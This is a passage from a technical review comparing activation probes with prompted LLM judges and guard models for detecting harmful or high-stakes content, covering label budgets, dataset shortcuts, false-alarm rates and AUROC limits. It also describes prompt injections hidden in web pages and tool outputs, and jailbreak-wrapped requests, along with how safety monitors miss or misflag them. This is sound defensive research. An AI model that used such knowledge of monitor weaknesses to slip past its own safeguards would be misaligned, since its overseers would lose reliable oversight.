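Jailbreak wrappers again make the task far harder for the 7B model, even though the probe was trained on the same wrappers. Policy violation differs from the other tasks in that a probe reaches an error of 0.20 with a few thousand labels but needs around a hundred thousand to reach 0.10, even at 72B. Besides label noise, a possible reason is that the answer depends on comparing a text with a policy clause, which may be harder to read from activations.

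These curves can't show whether probes need fewer labels than the alternatives, because Wu and Wei's paper, including its appendices, doesn't compare the probes with a prompted judge or a guard model. It uses language models only to help write, filter and check the data. The table gives the number of labels a probe needs to reach a given error, but not the error a judge would reach with no training labels. If a judge had an error of 0.10 on both general harm and jailbreaks, the 7B probe would need about 920 labels to match it on general harm, and wouldn't match it on jailbreaks even with a million.

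### Small budgets favour the simpler probe

The constants A, α and B above are for the all-layer probe, which is the wrong choice for a team with few labels. On the truth task with the 7B model, the last-token probe gets halfway to its error floor with about 100 labels, while the all-layer probe needs 2,100. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the last-token probe's AUROC is 0.28 higher. On the 32B model, the all-layer probe overtakes it at about 9,100 labels, close to the 9,300 that formulas fitted on the smaller models predicted. With a million labels, the all-layer probe is ahead by 0.08 on the 0.5B model but by less than 0.005 on the 32B and 72B models.

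A likely reason is that the all-layer probe must learn which layers and tokens matter, as well as what harm looks like. Wu and Wei found the same pattern when they compared ways of reading a single layer. With 100 labels, using only the last token gave an error 0.028 to 0.065 lower than using learned weights over the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, the learned weights gave the lower error, by 0.025 to 0.046.

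The published constants also predict too high an error for most deployed systems, because Wu and Wei fitted them on base models. Most deployed models are post-trained, meaning they have had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations. On the post-trained Qwen2.5 models, the last-token probe had a lower error on the truth task at every size. Its fitted B fell from 281 to 16, which moves the half-way point of the 7B model from about 100 labels to about 6. The figure of 6 is an extrapolation, since Wu and Wei tested nothing below 32 labels. But the measured errors were also lower than the formulas fitted on base models predicted, in all 56 comparisons and by 0.084 on average. Perhaps this is because the probe reads a token in the chat format just before the reply, where a post-trained model is ready to answer.

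### What saturated datasets do to few-shot claims

Published results with a few dozen labels often look far better than these curves, and the choice of dataset explains much of the gap. Wu and Wei also ran their Qwen2.5-7B probes on 26 public safety datasets. On many of them, the last-token probe was near its ceiling at 32 labels, leaving too little room for improvement to measure a curve. On others, it was still improving when all the available labels had been used.

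General harm can be compared fairly with public data because its requests come from public datasets of the same kind. To reach an error of 0.10, the all-layer probe needed at most 32 labels on half of the 14 public datasets that have a word-count score. It needed 920 labels on the general-harm pairs, where each harmless text shares most of its words with its harmful counterpart.

Many public tests take harmful prompts from one collection and harmless ones from another, which makes the task easy because the two also differ in topic, phrasing and length. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on such combinations and got accuracies above 98%. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, mostly scored above 95%. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the test prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a request to make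 a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still called 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites malicious. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, the probes classified 83% to 100% of the rewrites correctly, because they had largely learned how the harmful collection phrased its requests.

Probes do save labels. Wu and Wei trained their word-count classifiers on most of each dataset. With only 32 examples, a word counter would probably do badly, because most of the words in the test set would be missing from its training examples. A probe can generalise from a few alarming words to many others because a language model's activations for "poison" and "bomb" are close together. But a probe can perform this well by learning only what sounds harmful, and results on a saturated dataset can't show whether it has learned anything more.

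Comparisons between probes and judges are also less reliable when scores are near the ceiling. A probe trained on 32 labels from a dataset can learn that dataset's quirks, such as harmful prompts being shorter or always starting with a verb. A judge working from a written policy has no access to these quirks. If the probe scores 0.97 and the judge 0.94, the difference may come entirely from cues that won't exist in deployment.

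One way to check whether a probe has learned more than vocabulary is to train a text-only classifier on the same examples and test both on harmless prompts with alarming words. Tsatsos (2026) did this in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that pairs harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones, such as how to kill a person. On kinds of prompt absent from training, probes with about 400 labels beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the lead was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. So probes trained on a few hundred labels can learn more than vocabulary, but these probes did not reliably distinguish harmful prompts from ones that only sound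 harmful.

Minimal pairs have the opposite bias and can make a probe look less useful than it would be on ordinary traffic. Most harmless messages to a chatbot are about recipes, homework or code and do not resemble requests for weapons. A probe that only recognises alarming vocabulary could still help there, for example in selecting conversations for a second check. It would do worst on messages from nurses, novelists and security engineers, who use the same words for harmless purposes.

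### A handful of positives among thousands of negatives

So far the harmful and harmless examples have come in roughly equal numbers. In practice a team may have only three examples of a new harm but as many harmless conversations as it wants. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) studies this situation. The paper comes from FAR.AI and first appeared at a workshop in 2025.

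Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes on two tasks. Probes on Gemma-2-9b, Google's open model, had to recognise spam (the positives) in the Enron e-mail collection. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had to detect dishonest answers (the positives) that the model gave under pressure, although it had answered correctly when asked neutrally. For each number of positives, they compared training on an equal number of negatives with training on all available negatives, which were 1,750 non-spam e-mails or 340 honest answers. The table shows the average change from using all the negatives, for the five best kinds of probe. The last two rows show results for the e-mail probes on text messages.

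| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail spam | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| E-mail spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text-message spam | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text-message spam | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help when positives are very scarce, and a simple calculation shows roughly how much to expect. Consider the difference-of-means probe again. If the noise in one dimension has variance σ², then the noise in the difference between the class means has variance

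σ² (1/n₁ + 1/n₀),

for n₁ positives and n₀ negatives. With 5 of each, this is 0.4σ². With 5 positives and 1,750 negatives it is 0.2σ², which is what 10 of each would give. In this model, unlimited negatives are worth at most a doubling of the positives. Logistic regression can gain somewhat more, because thousands of negatives also show which directions vary a lot in ordinary text and so deserve little weight. But harmless data can't replace harmful examples, and on text messages the recall fell.

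Tyagi and Heimersheim also created positives by giving GPT-4o-mini the real spam e-mails and asking it for new and varied ones. Adding one model-written e-mail for each real one worked best for the top five probes. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real e-mails. Bringing the total to 10 or 20 times the real number made most probes worse, especially when they started from very few real examples.

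Some of the generated e-mails were nearly identical, which limits how much new information they add. GPT-4o-mini also wrote only spam, so its style is confounded with the spam label, and a probe can lower its training error by learning to recognise that style. The more model-written positives there are, the more this lowers the error. Having the same model write harmless e-mails too might remove the confound, although the study didn't test this.

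The word "reliable" in the title is too strong for this evidence. Spam is an easy concept, and the study didn't compare the probes with a word-count classifier. Picking the five best of 13 kinds of probe by their test results also requires labels that a team with only three positive examples doesn't have. More importantly, the researchers kept only e-mails that Gemma had classified correctly when prompted with a few examples. This makes sense for studying whether a probe can recover information the model already has. But a judge using the same model and prompt would make no errors on the test e-mails, so the study can't show that a probe is better than prompting the model.

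### A curve still improving at a million labels

Alfano and colleagues trained the Iris Cyber Probe, a small recurrent network that reads activations, on between 10 and 1,041,072 labelled chunks of conversation. Its detection of harmful chunks was still improving at the largest size. A simpler network that scores each token separately did about as well with 10,000 chunks but improved less with more data. As with the last-token and all-layer probes, the more complex design needed many labels before it pulled ahead.

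The truth-task formula would not predict such a long improvement. The Iris Cyber Probe reads Beam, a model from Reflection AI that uses 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for each token. With N = 23 and B = 3,400, the half-way point is about 700 labels, and less than 1% of the distance remains at 100,000. The exponent from the general-harm task, g = 0.42, is more realistic. With the same half-way point, 11% of the distance remains at 100,000 labels and 4.5% at a million, so the curve would still be falling. This comparison is rough because the probe isn't linear and its task is different.

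The million chunks come from only 52,387 conversations, or about 20 chunks each. The smaller training sets consist of whole conversations, so ten chunks may be a single conversation. The results for small training sets also depended on many labels outside those sets. For training sets of up to 10,000 chunks, Alfano and colleagues chose when to stop training by checking performance on 1,597 other labelled conversations, which contain about 29,000 labelled chunks if they are of average length. The low end of the curve therefore doesn't show how well a probe performs when only a few labels are available. The choice of when to stop mattered most for the small training sets, where longer training could make the probe worse on new data.

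The source of the labels mattered as well as their number. Alfano and colleagues trained one version of the probe on 325,469 chunks from their own simulated attacks and another on 316,228 chunks that also included real deployment data and purchased data. They scored both by the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5. On deployment and purchased conversations, the probe trained on mixed data scored 0.836 and the one trained only on simulated attacks scored 0.698, although the mixed set had slightly fewer labels. On new simulated attacks, the mixed-data probe scored only 0.007 lower.

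## Probes and judges compared on small label budgets

Four studies from 2024 to 2026 tested probes against prompted judges on the same texts, with mixed results. In one, a probe trained on 15 labels beat GPT-4o, but in another, a probe trained on about 8,000 examples lost to a prompted Llama model.

### Fifteen labels against GPT-4o

Researchers at Neudesic, an IBM-owned company, made the boldest early claim for probes. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on very small models, including Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose activations have only 896 numbers. Each probe learned from between 5 and 3,000 labelled messages and was tested on about 1,700 others. They compared the probes with GPT-4o, used as a judge, and two sizes of Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3, none of which received labels from this data.

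The scores are weighted F1, which here is roughly the average of the F1 for unsafe messages and the F1 for safe ones.

| Classifier | Labels from this data | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0 | 0.65 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0.82 |
| Probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B, middle layer | 5 | 0.82 |
| Same probe | 15 | 0.87 |
| Same probe, best result | Up to 3,000 | 0.95 |

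Sawtell and colleagues drew all 5,000 messages into one pool and split it at random, so the training and test messages were very similar. Every unsafe message came from SALAD, a collection of harmful questions, and every safe one from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a record of real chatbot conversations. A probe could therefore score well by learning the typical phrasing of the harmful collection, as Wang, Wei and colleagues' probes largely did. Sawtell and colleagues didn't test on a third collection.

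*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives an idea of how much a random split can inflate a probe's score. It reports tests of a probe for malicious prompts, each on a dataset left out of the probe's training data. Accuracy averaged about 82%, but on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, it was 43% or 65%, depending on which token the probe read. These figures come from a different model and different data, so they don't show exactly how far Sawtell's 0.95 would fall on unfamiliar sources, but they suggest the drop would be large.

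F1 also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because the probe learns the boundary between safe and unsafe from its labels, while GPT-4o has to apply its own threshold. A judge could rank every unsafe message above every safe one and still get a poor F1 because it labels too many unsafe messages as safe. The Llama Guard results are consistent with this. A probe on the activations of the 1B guard reached 0.77 with 15 labels, while the guard's own verdicts scored 0.65, so the activations contained enough information to do better on this data. The probe may have learned from those labels to recognize harm, or only where the boundary lies in this dataset.

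The study's second task is a fairer test, because the harmful and harmless examples come from one dataset. The classifier sees a chatbot's instructions and a user's message, and must decide whether the message tries to make the chatbot break those instructions. GPT-4o scored 0.92. A probe on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B matched it with 55 labels, while probes on the first and last layers needed 900 and 1,000. Sawtell and colleagues identified the best layer from test results, which took many more labels, so a team with only 55 might not have picked it. The choice of layer hardly mattered on the first, easier task, where even a probe on the last layer beat GPT-4o with 35 labels.

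### Asking the question before probing

Four months later Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, compared probes on GPT-4o with GPT-4o's own answers. They used the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits as the judge's score and compared the methods by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Two of the four tasks were detecting harassment and violence in passages labelled by experts. The others were spotting GPT-4o's factual errors and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

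Asking the model directly was a strong baseline when labels were few, but with enough labels even the plain last-token probe could overtake it. Tillman and Mossing plot these crossings but don't give the label counts. A fifth of the passages went into the test set, including 149 with harassment and 222 with violence. That leaves roughly 600 and 890 positives for training, and the team added equal numbers of negatives. Any crossing must therefore lie below about 1,200 labels for harassment and 1,780 for violence. More exact readings from the plots would mean little, since an AUROC near 0.95 on the harassment test has a standard error of about 0.013.

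The most label-efficient method in the study was a mixture of the two approaches, which Tillman and Mossing call prompted probing. It works as follows:

1. Put the passage into a new message to the model, as plain text.
2. After the passage, ask whether it contains the harm in question, and tell the model to answer yes or no.
3. Run the model up to the point where it would begin its answer.
4. Take the activation of the last token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, and classify it with logistic regression.

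The question causes the model to concentrate information about harassment at the last token. The prompted probe outperformed the plain probe by the widest margin when there were few labels. When the two scored equally on familiar kinds of text, the prompted probe also did at least as well on unfamiliar kinds. However, it loses the plain probe's main practical advantage because the model must process the passage a second time, so it needs about as much compute as a judge.

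A little algebra shows how close the two methods are. A language model computes the logit of each possible next word as a weighted sum of its final activation, so the judge's score is

logit("Yes") − logit("No") = (u_yes − u_no)·h,

where h is the final activation after rescaling, and u_yes and u_no are the model's weights for the two words. A judge that answers yes or no in one step is therefore already a linear probe. Its weights come from the model's general training and cost no safety labels. Prompted probing replaces them with weights fitted to the labels, at an earlier layer. When there are ten labels the fitted weights are noisy and the model's own may well be better. When there are a thousand, the fitted weights can follow the experts' definition of harassment where it differs from the model's.

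For the same reason, a probe can be more accurate than a judge on the same model. A probe on the final activation could always copy the judge's weights, so with unlimited labels from the same source it should do at least as well as the judge, and possibly better. The limit on the probe is the number of labels. *Prefix Probing* (2025) instead treats each model's F1 as a prompted classifier as the upper bound on what that model can achieve, and scores other detectors relative to it.

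Since both scores are available once the model has read the question, Tillman and Mossing also trained a second small classifier on the probe's and judge's outputs together. It roughly matched whichever was better but didn't clearly beat it. That is still useful to a team that can't tell whether the probe or the judge would do better.

The probes' largest lead was in detecting GPT-4o's factual errors, but this result may overstate what they can do. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Since every answer to a question has the same label, a probe can succeed by recognising questions that GPT-4o tends to get wrong, without checking the answer. The harassment and violence tasks don't have this shortcut, and they are closer to what a safety classifier has to do.

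The study does not include a fine-tuned classifier in its comparison. Tillman and Mossing mention anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence. A team that already has a good guard model for its policy may therefore gain no accuracy from a probe.

### Synthetic training data and real conversations

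In a harder test, McKenzie and colleagues trained the probe to flag high-stakes conversations, those in which the model's answer, such as medical advice, could do serious damage. They trained it on conversations that GPT-4o had written, then tested it on 6,461 conversations from six existing datasets. These include requests to chatbots, medical records, tool use, social-media posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful replies.

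The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on fresh synthetic conversations and averaged 0.916 on the six test sets. The table compares the probe with prompted judges.

| Classifier | Mean AUROC on the six test sets |
|---|---|
| Prompted Llama-3.3-70B | 0.970 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-27B | 0.945 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | 0.916 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 |
| Prompted Gemma-3-12B | 0.908 |
| Prompted Llama-3.2-1B | 0.766 |
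| Prompted Gemma-3-1B | 0.713 |

Elsewhere the paper gives lower figures for two of the judges, 0.929 for the 70B model and 0.877 for the 8B one. The 70B judge beats the probe on either figure, but the probe's lead over the 8B judge depends on which figure is right. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best judge caught 55% of high-stakes conversations and the probe caught 43%.

A word-count classifier trained on the same synthetic data did far worse on the test sets, so the probe had learned more than a list of alarming words. The probe did better than every other classifier except the prompted 70B model on the attempts to provoke harmful replies, but worse than nearly all of them, including small models, on the mental-health posts. The researchers don't know why it did poorly on those posts, though they noticed false alarms on very short ones with no context, such as a question about a schedule.

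They also compared probes with fine-tuned models as the amount of synthetic training data grew. The probes needed about as many labels as a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and fewer than a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. Probes with mean pooling did best on the smallest training sets, and those with softmax or attention pooling needed more data to outperform them. This agrees with Wu and Wei's finding that simpler probes do better on small label budgets. When trained on all the synthetic data, however, the fine-tuned 8B model tended to score higher than the probes. The fine-tuned models also varied a lot between training runs, so they might have needed fewer labels with more careful tuning.

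The ranking changed when the probe was trained on labels from the kinds of text it would be tested on. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that 32 such labels raised its mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than every other classifier compared, including the prompted 70B judge. The synthetic data still helped at 256 labels, since a probe trained only on the new labels did worse. Training on the synthetic conversations first and then on the new labels worked best.

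This is good evidence that a small number of relevant labels can be more useful than thousands of less relevant ones. It is weaker evidence that probes use such labels better than fine-tuned models or prompted judges do. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that they never gave the new labels to the fine-tuned models, which might have gained as much or more. Labels affected the judge only through the choice among four prompt templates, which conveys at most two bits of information however many labels inform it. By contrast, the 256 new labels could adjust all 16,384 of the attention probe's weights. The experiment also covered only the four datasets with spare labelled conversations, so it left out the mental-health posts, on which the probe had done worst.

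### The same 256 labels for every method

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, came closer to a matched comparison. They gave each method the same 256 human labels and scored every method on the same items. In their preference judgement task, a model reads a question and two answers and must say which answer people preferred, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

Their main probe is unusually small. For each layer, they apply the model's own output weights to that layer's activation to see which answer the model would choose if it stopped there. This gives one number per layer, and logistic regression combines them. A 40-layer model's probe has 40 weights and a constant. They compare the probe with the judge's plain verdict and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small additions to the model's weights, which stay fixed. The table gives the average accuracy for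 four judges on three benchmarks.

| Method | Mean | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict | 0.550 | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| Probe | 0.634 | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.724 | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 |

The probe's whole advantage over the verdict comes from LLMBar. LLMBar's designers made the worse answer look better on the surface, often by making it longer, and the judges choose it so often that they do worse than guessing. A classifier that sees only the answers' lengths gets about 0.80 there, so the probe could have learned just to prefer the shorter answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked this by removing the influence of length and eight other surface features. In a larger test with 50 judges, the small probe scored 0.61 after this correction and a probe on the activations themselves scored 0.69, against about 0.50 for the same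 probes trained on shuffled labels. So the models did represent something about quality that their verdicts left out, though less than the headline scores suggest.

PKU-SafeRLHF is the benchmark closest to safety classification, since people compared the two answers on safety. There the probe lost to the plain verdict by 0.075, even though one of the probe's inputs, the number from the last layer, is essentially that verdict. Putting all the weight on that input would have come close to copying the judge. With 256 labels, the fitting procedure probably fit chance patterns in the other layers instead. LoRA gained 0.086 from the same labels, so they did contain useful information.

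The gain on LLMBar probably doesn't carry over well to detecting harm, because it comes from judges being misled by position and length when they compare two answers, and a safety classifier usually classifies one text at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram also tested judges that score a single answer against written criteria, which is much closer to applying a safety policy. On two such benchmarks, each with 80 human scores, reading the activations gave no advantage. Across eight preference benchmarks, the probe's gain correlated closely with how well length alone predicted the human label (rank correlation 0.90). A probe helps most when something systematically distorts the judge's verdict, so a safety team should look for such a distortion before collecting labels.

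The comparison with fine-tuning carries over better, at least as a warning that a probe can look much better or much worse than fine-tuning depending on how well the fine-tuning was done. LoRA beat the probe by 0.09 on average with the same 256 labels, which contradicts the common assumption that fine-tuning needs far more data. But the probe won in another experiment, where Mukherjee and Sitaram trained all 23.6 billion weights of a Mistral model on 3,349 labels, using a standard recipe that they didn't tune. The fine-tuned model scored 0.659, below the untouched model's 0.700 and the probe's 0.753. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy on the safety pairs from 0.716 to 0.569.

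Fine-tuning may also need fewer labels when the model keeps its original output layer. McKenzie's fine-tuned models had new output layers, which had to be trained from scratch to produce a verdict. A judge that keeps its output layer can already produce one, so the labels only have to correct it. This might explain why fine-tuning did so well with 256 labels in the other study and seemed to need many more in McKenzie's, although the tasks and models also differ.

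### Labels inside the judge's prompt

Mukherjee and Sitaram's label budget doesn't put all methods on equal terms, because some in their wider comparison can't use labels. Taking a majority vote over five verdicts, or telling the judge to ignore length, works the same with 256 labels as with none. A fairer contest would let the judge read some of the labelled examples.

Tillman and Mossing placed between 1 and 32 randomly chosen examples in GPT-4o's prompt, each with its correct answer, and saw no benefit. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the judge worse. They suggest that the examples may have contained little beyond what the model had already learned, or that the model couldn't extract the new information. GPT-4o may also have handled long prompts poorly. The passages were often hundreds of tokens long, so 32 of them make a prompt of perhaps 10,000 tokens.

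*Seeing the Unseen* (2026) reports the opposite for detecting illicit promotion online. A Mistral model did better with 32 labelled examples in its prompt than with no examples. With the labels removed from those examples, it did worse than with no examples, so the benefit came from the labels and not from seeing typical posts.

The same paper tests what the model learns from the labels by swapping them or replacing them with meaningless symbols. With fewer than 16 examples, the model relied heavily on what the label words normally mean. In one test, swapped and meaningless labels worked about as well as the real ones from 32 examples on, so by then the model must have been learning the rule from the examples. In another test, meaningful labels were clearly better at every number of examples. A handful of examples may therefore do little to change what a judge already counts as harmful, and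 Tillman and Mossing's largest prompt had only just enough examples for this to begin to change.

The two results leave open whether a judge with examples beats a probe trained on the same ones. Tillman and Mossing's experiment comes closest to a direct test, and the probe did better in it once labels were plentiful. But they chose the examples at random and used a model that is now old. None of these studies used labels to find the judge's mistakes and rewrite its instruction, as a person writing a policy would. That could be the best use of 30 labels, since one added sentence can correct a whole class of errors.

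### Why the contests disagree

The conditions of the tests differ in ways that favour one side or the other.

| Study | Training and test text | Source of the test labels | What the judge got from the labels | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtell and colleagues, harmful messages | Same pool | Which collection the message came from | Nothing | Probe, from 15 labels |
| Tillman and Mossing, harassment and violence | Same pool | Experts | Up to 32 examples | Probe, once it has enough labels |
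| McKenzie and colleagues, synthetic training only | Different | GPT-4o | A choice of four prompts | Large judge |
| The same, with 256 deployment labels added | Partly the same | GPT-4o | A choice of four prompts | Probe |
| Mukherjee and Sitaram, safety pairs | Same benchmark | People | Nothing | Judge, at 256 labels |

The similarity of training and test text has the clearest effect on whether the probe beats the judge. In the high-stakes study, the model, judge and test sets stayed the same, and the probe went from trailing the judge to beating it when it was trained on labels from text similar to the test sets. The other studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but the probe needed the fewest labels to win in the comparison where training and test text were most alike.

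Wu and Wei's learning-curve formula helps to show how this works. Suppose a probe's error falls from 0.5 towards a floor F and gets half-way there with D₀ labels. If the judge has a constant error J, setting the two errors equal gives the number of labels at which the probe catches up:

n = D₀ · (0.5 − J) / (J − F).

This example sets D₀ to 100, which is about what Wu and Wei found for a last-token probe on a 7B model judging whether statements are true. The floor of 0.05 is invented.

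| Judge's AUROC | Labels the probe needs to catch up |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 200 |
| 0.85 | 350 |
| 0.90 | 800 |
| 0.93 | 2,150 |
| 0.95 or more | Never |

The probe is the same in every row, and only the judge changes. A better prompt or a newer model could easily raise the judge's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.93, which in this example multiplies the number of labels the probe needs by six. The number of labels a probe needs to beat a judge therefore depends largely on the particular judge. The judges in these four comparisons are mostly models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well be harder to beat.

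Training on text unlike that seen in deployment raises the floor F. In the high-stakes study, the probe's error on the test sets was 0.084 and the large judge's was at most 0.071. If the probe was already near its floor, more synthetic data would not have closed this gap, however much was added. Labels from deployment lowered the floor, which is why a small number of them closed the gap when thousands of synthetic labels had not.

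The comparison also depends on who wrote the labels. In the high-stakes study, the 70B judge got almost the same question that GPT-4o had answered to produce the labels. This gave the judge an advantage, because it only had to answer as another language model would. In the OpenAI study, experts labelled passages for the company's moderation categories, while the judge got a one-sentence question about harassment or violence and no policy. Only the probe could learn from the labels where the experts drew the line. Giving the judge the experts' written guidelines would better test what labels add, and might remove much of the probe's lead.

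Another cause is the variety of cases one label has to cover. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations for three concepts and tested them on 14 datasets. The study tested no judges, so it helps explain only the probes' results in these comparisons. On Google's Gemma-3-27B, high-stakes probes levelled off at 110 to 170 conversations when the generator had a description of the test data. Probes for harmful replies mostly levelled off at 110 to 350, and probes for whether a reply follows the user's instruction needed 350 or more. These counts exclude the 290 to 1,908 labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training.

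The difference between the concepts lay in how well training on one kind of conversation transferred to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes conversation reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the other kinds, compared with 0.86 for harmful replies and 0.80 for instruction-following, where one failure might be an unjustified refusal and another a contradiction of a source document. In a mixed training set for instruction-following, about five examples improved the probe as much as one example of the kind being tested. The data don't suggest that instruction-following is harder to detect in itself. When a probe was trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, it got half of its total improvement from about 7 to 11 synthetic examples under all three concepts.

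So high-stakes detection is an easy case for a small label budget, which fits with the large gain McKenzie's team got from 32 deployment labels. Their result may not hold for a policy that groups fraud, self-harm and weapons. A team can check this before it has any real traffic by generating a few dozen examples of each kind of harm, training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. If the scores are low, the team should set aside labels for each kind separately, since spreading 60 labels over six unrelated harms gives only ten each.

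## Detection when false alarms must be rare

Many of the test sets described so far contain about as many harmful texts as harmless ones, but in real traffic harmful conversations are far rarer. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 10,000 harmless conversations, however many harmful ones it catches. The table assumes a recall of 80%.

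| False-positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 89% |

Even if recall in the first row were 100%, only 1.0% of flags would be correct. At two minutes per flag, reviewing the first row's flags would take more than 300 hours. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would block 10,000 harmless ones to stop 80 harmful ones. It needs to know the recall at a false-positive rate of perhaps 0.1% or lower, which many papers don't report.

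### What AUROC leaves out

The AUROC is the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. Rates below 1% therefore count for only a hundredth of the average, although an operator may never use any others. In an invented example, classifier A scores 80% of harmful texts above every harmless one and ranks the other 20% no better than chance. Classifier B scores every harmful text above 80% of the harmless ones, but can't tell harmful texts from the remaining 20%. Both have an AUROC of 0.90, but at a 1% false-positive rate A detects about 80% of harmful texts and B about 5%.

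| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Recall at 20% FPR | 84% | 100% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 80% | 5% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% FPR | 0.90 | 0.61 |

At an FPR of 1%, each classifier would raise 10,000 false alarms in the million conversations above, but A would catch 80 harmful conversations and B only 5.

The last row of the table uses partial AUROC, which measures performance only at low false-positive rates. If A₁₀ is the area under the curve of recall against FPR between 0 and 10%, then the version that Alfano and colleagues use is

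pAUROC₁₀ = ½ · [1 + (A₁₀ − 0.005) / (0.1 − 0.005)].

The formula rescales the area so that guessing, with an area of 0.005, scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier, with an area of 0.1, scores 1. Classifier B has an A₁₀ of 0.025, which gives a score of 0.61. Partial AUROC is an improvement, but nine-tenths of its range still lies above 1% FPR, so it can't replace measuring recall directly at the rate an operator intends to use. In the high-stakes study, a probe with a mean AUROC of 0.916 caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations at 1% FPR.

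An AUROC can also be high because the harmless examples in the test are too easy. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes for malicious instructions hidden in the web pages and tool outputs that an AI agent reads. On the usual tests, a classifier that used only text lengths and the position in the conversation reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 41% to 80% of conversations that were identical to an attack but without the injection, and 92% to 98% of harmless texts formatted like an injection.

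Kale and Vishwanath added injection-free conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data and changed nothing else. In applications the probe had seen in training, false alarms fell to 4–27% on the injection-free conversations and 3–16% on the look-alikes. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91%. The false alarms therefore came mostly from the choice of training examples. A classifier that reads only text also improved with the same data, so the remedy isn't specific to probes.

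### Comparing at the same false-alarm rate

A yes-or-no judge has no threshold to adjust, so its recall and FPR depend on the wording of its prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* tests four versions of a judge's prompt on 10,054 texts, some with injected instructions hidden in them. One version caught 11% of the injections with an FPR of 1.4%, while another caught 93% with an FPR of 18.9%. In a million harmless texts of the same kind, the first would raise 14,000 false alarms and the second 189,000. Comparing a probe with only one of these versions would be weak evidence of which method is better.

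ProtectAI and Deepset each fine-tuned a small text classifier to detect prompt injection. ProtectAI's flagged 4.2% of harmless texts but caught only 8% of the hidden injections. Deepset's caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts. Comparing recall alone would put Deepset's classifier far ahead, even though it raises too many false alarms for almost anyone to use.

A fairer method is to set the probe's threshold so that it raises exactly as many false alarms as its rival, and then compare recall. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, did this with an unusual rival, the monitored model's own refusals. A model that refuses a request has in effect classified it as harmful, at no extra cost. If the model refuses a share π of harmful requests, the probe's gain in recall over the refusals is

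Δ = −π(1 − h_ref) + (1 − π)h_ans,

where h_ref is the probe's recall on harmful requests that the model refused and h_ans is its recall on those that the model answered. The first term is the loss from refused requests that the probe misses. The second is the gain from answered requests that it catches, and these are what an operator wants a monitor for.

Across 15 models, probes that read the last token before the reply caught 44% of harmful requests, while the models' own refusals caught 32%. The 12-point gain is less useful than it looks because the probe's score followed each model's decision to refuse. A request that the model is fully willing to answer will probably get past the probe too. Part of the gain also came from refusals that the researchers missed because the replies contained none of the phrases they searched for.

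Probes that read the last token of the request itself were largely independent of the model's decision to refuse. But they caught fewer harmful requests than the model's refusals did, and did no better than text classifiers trained on the same examples. The tests were hard because they used requests that had been reworded and wrapped in persuasion or jailbreak prompts, so the probes would probably score better on ordinary requests. Still, the results show that an operator should compare a probe with the model's existing refusals as well as with other classifiers.

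### The Iris Cyber Probe

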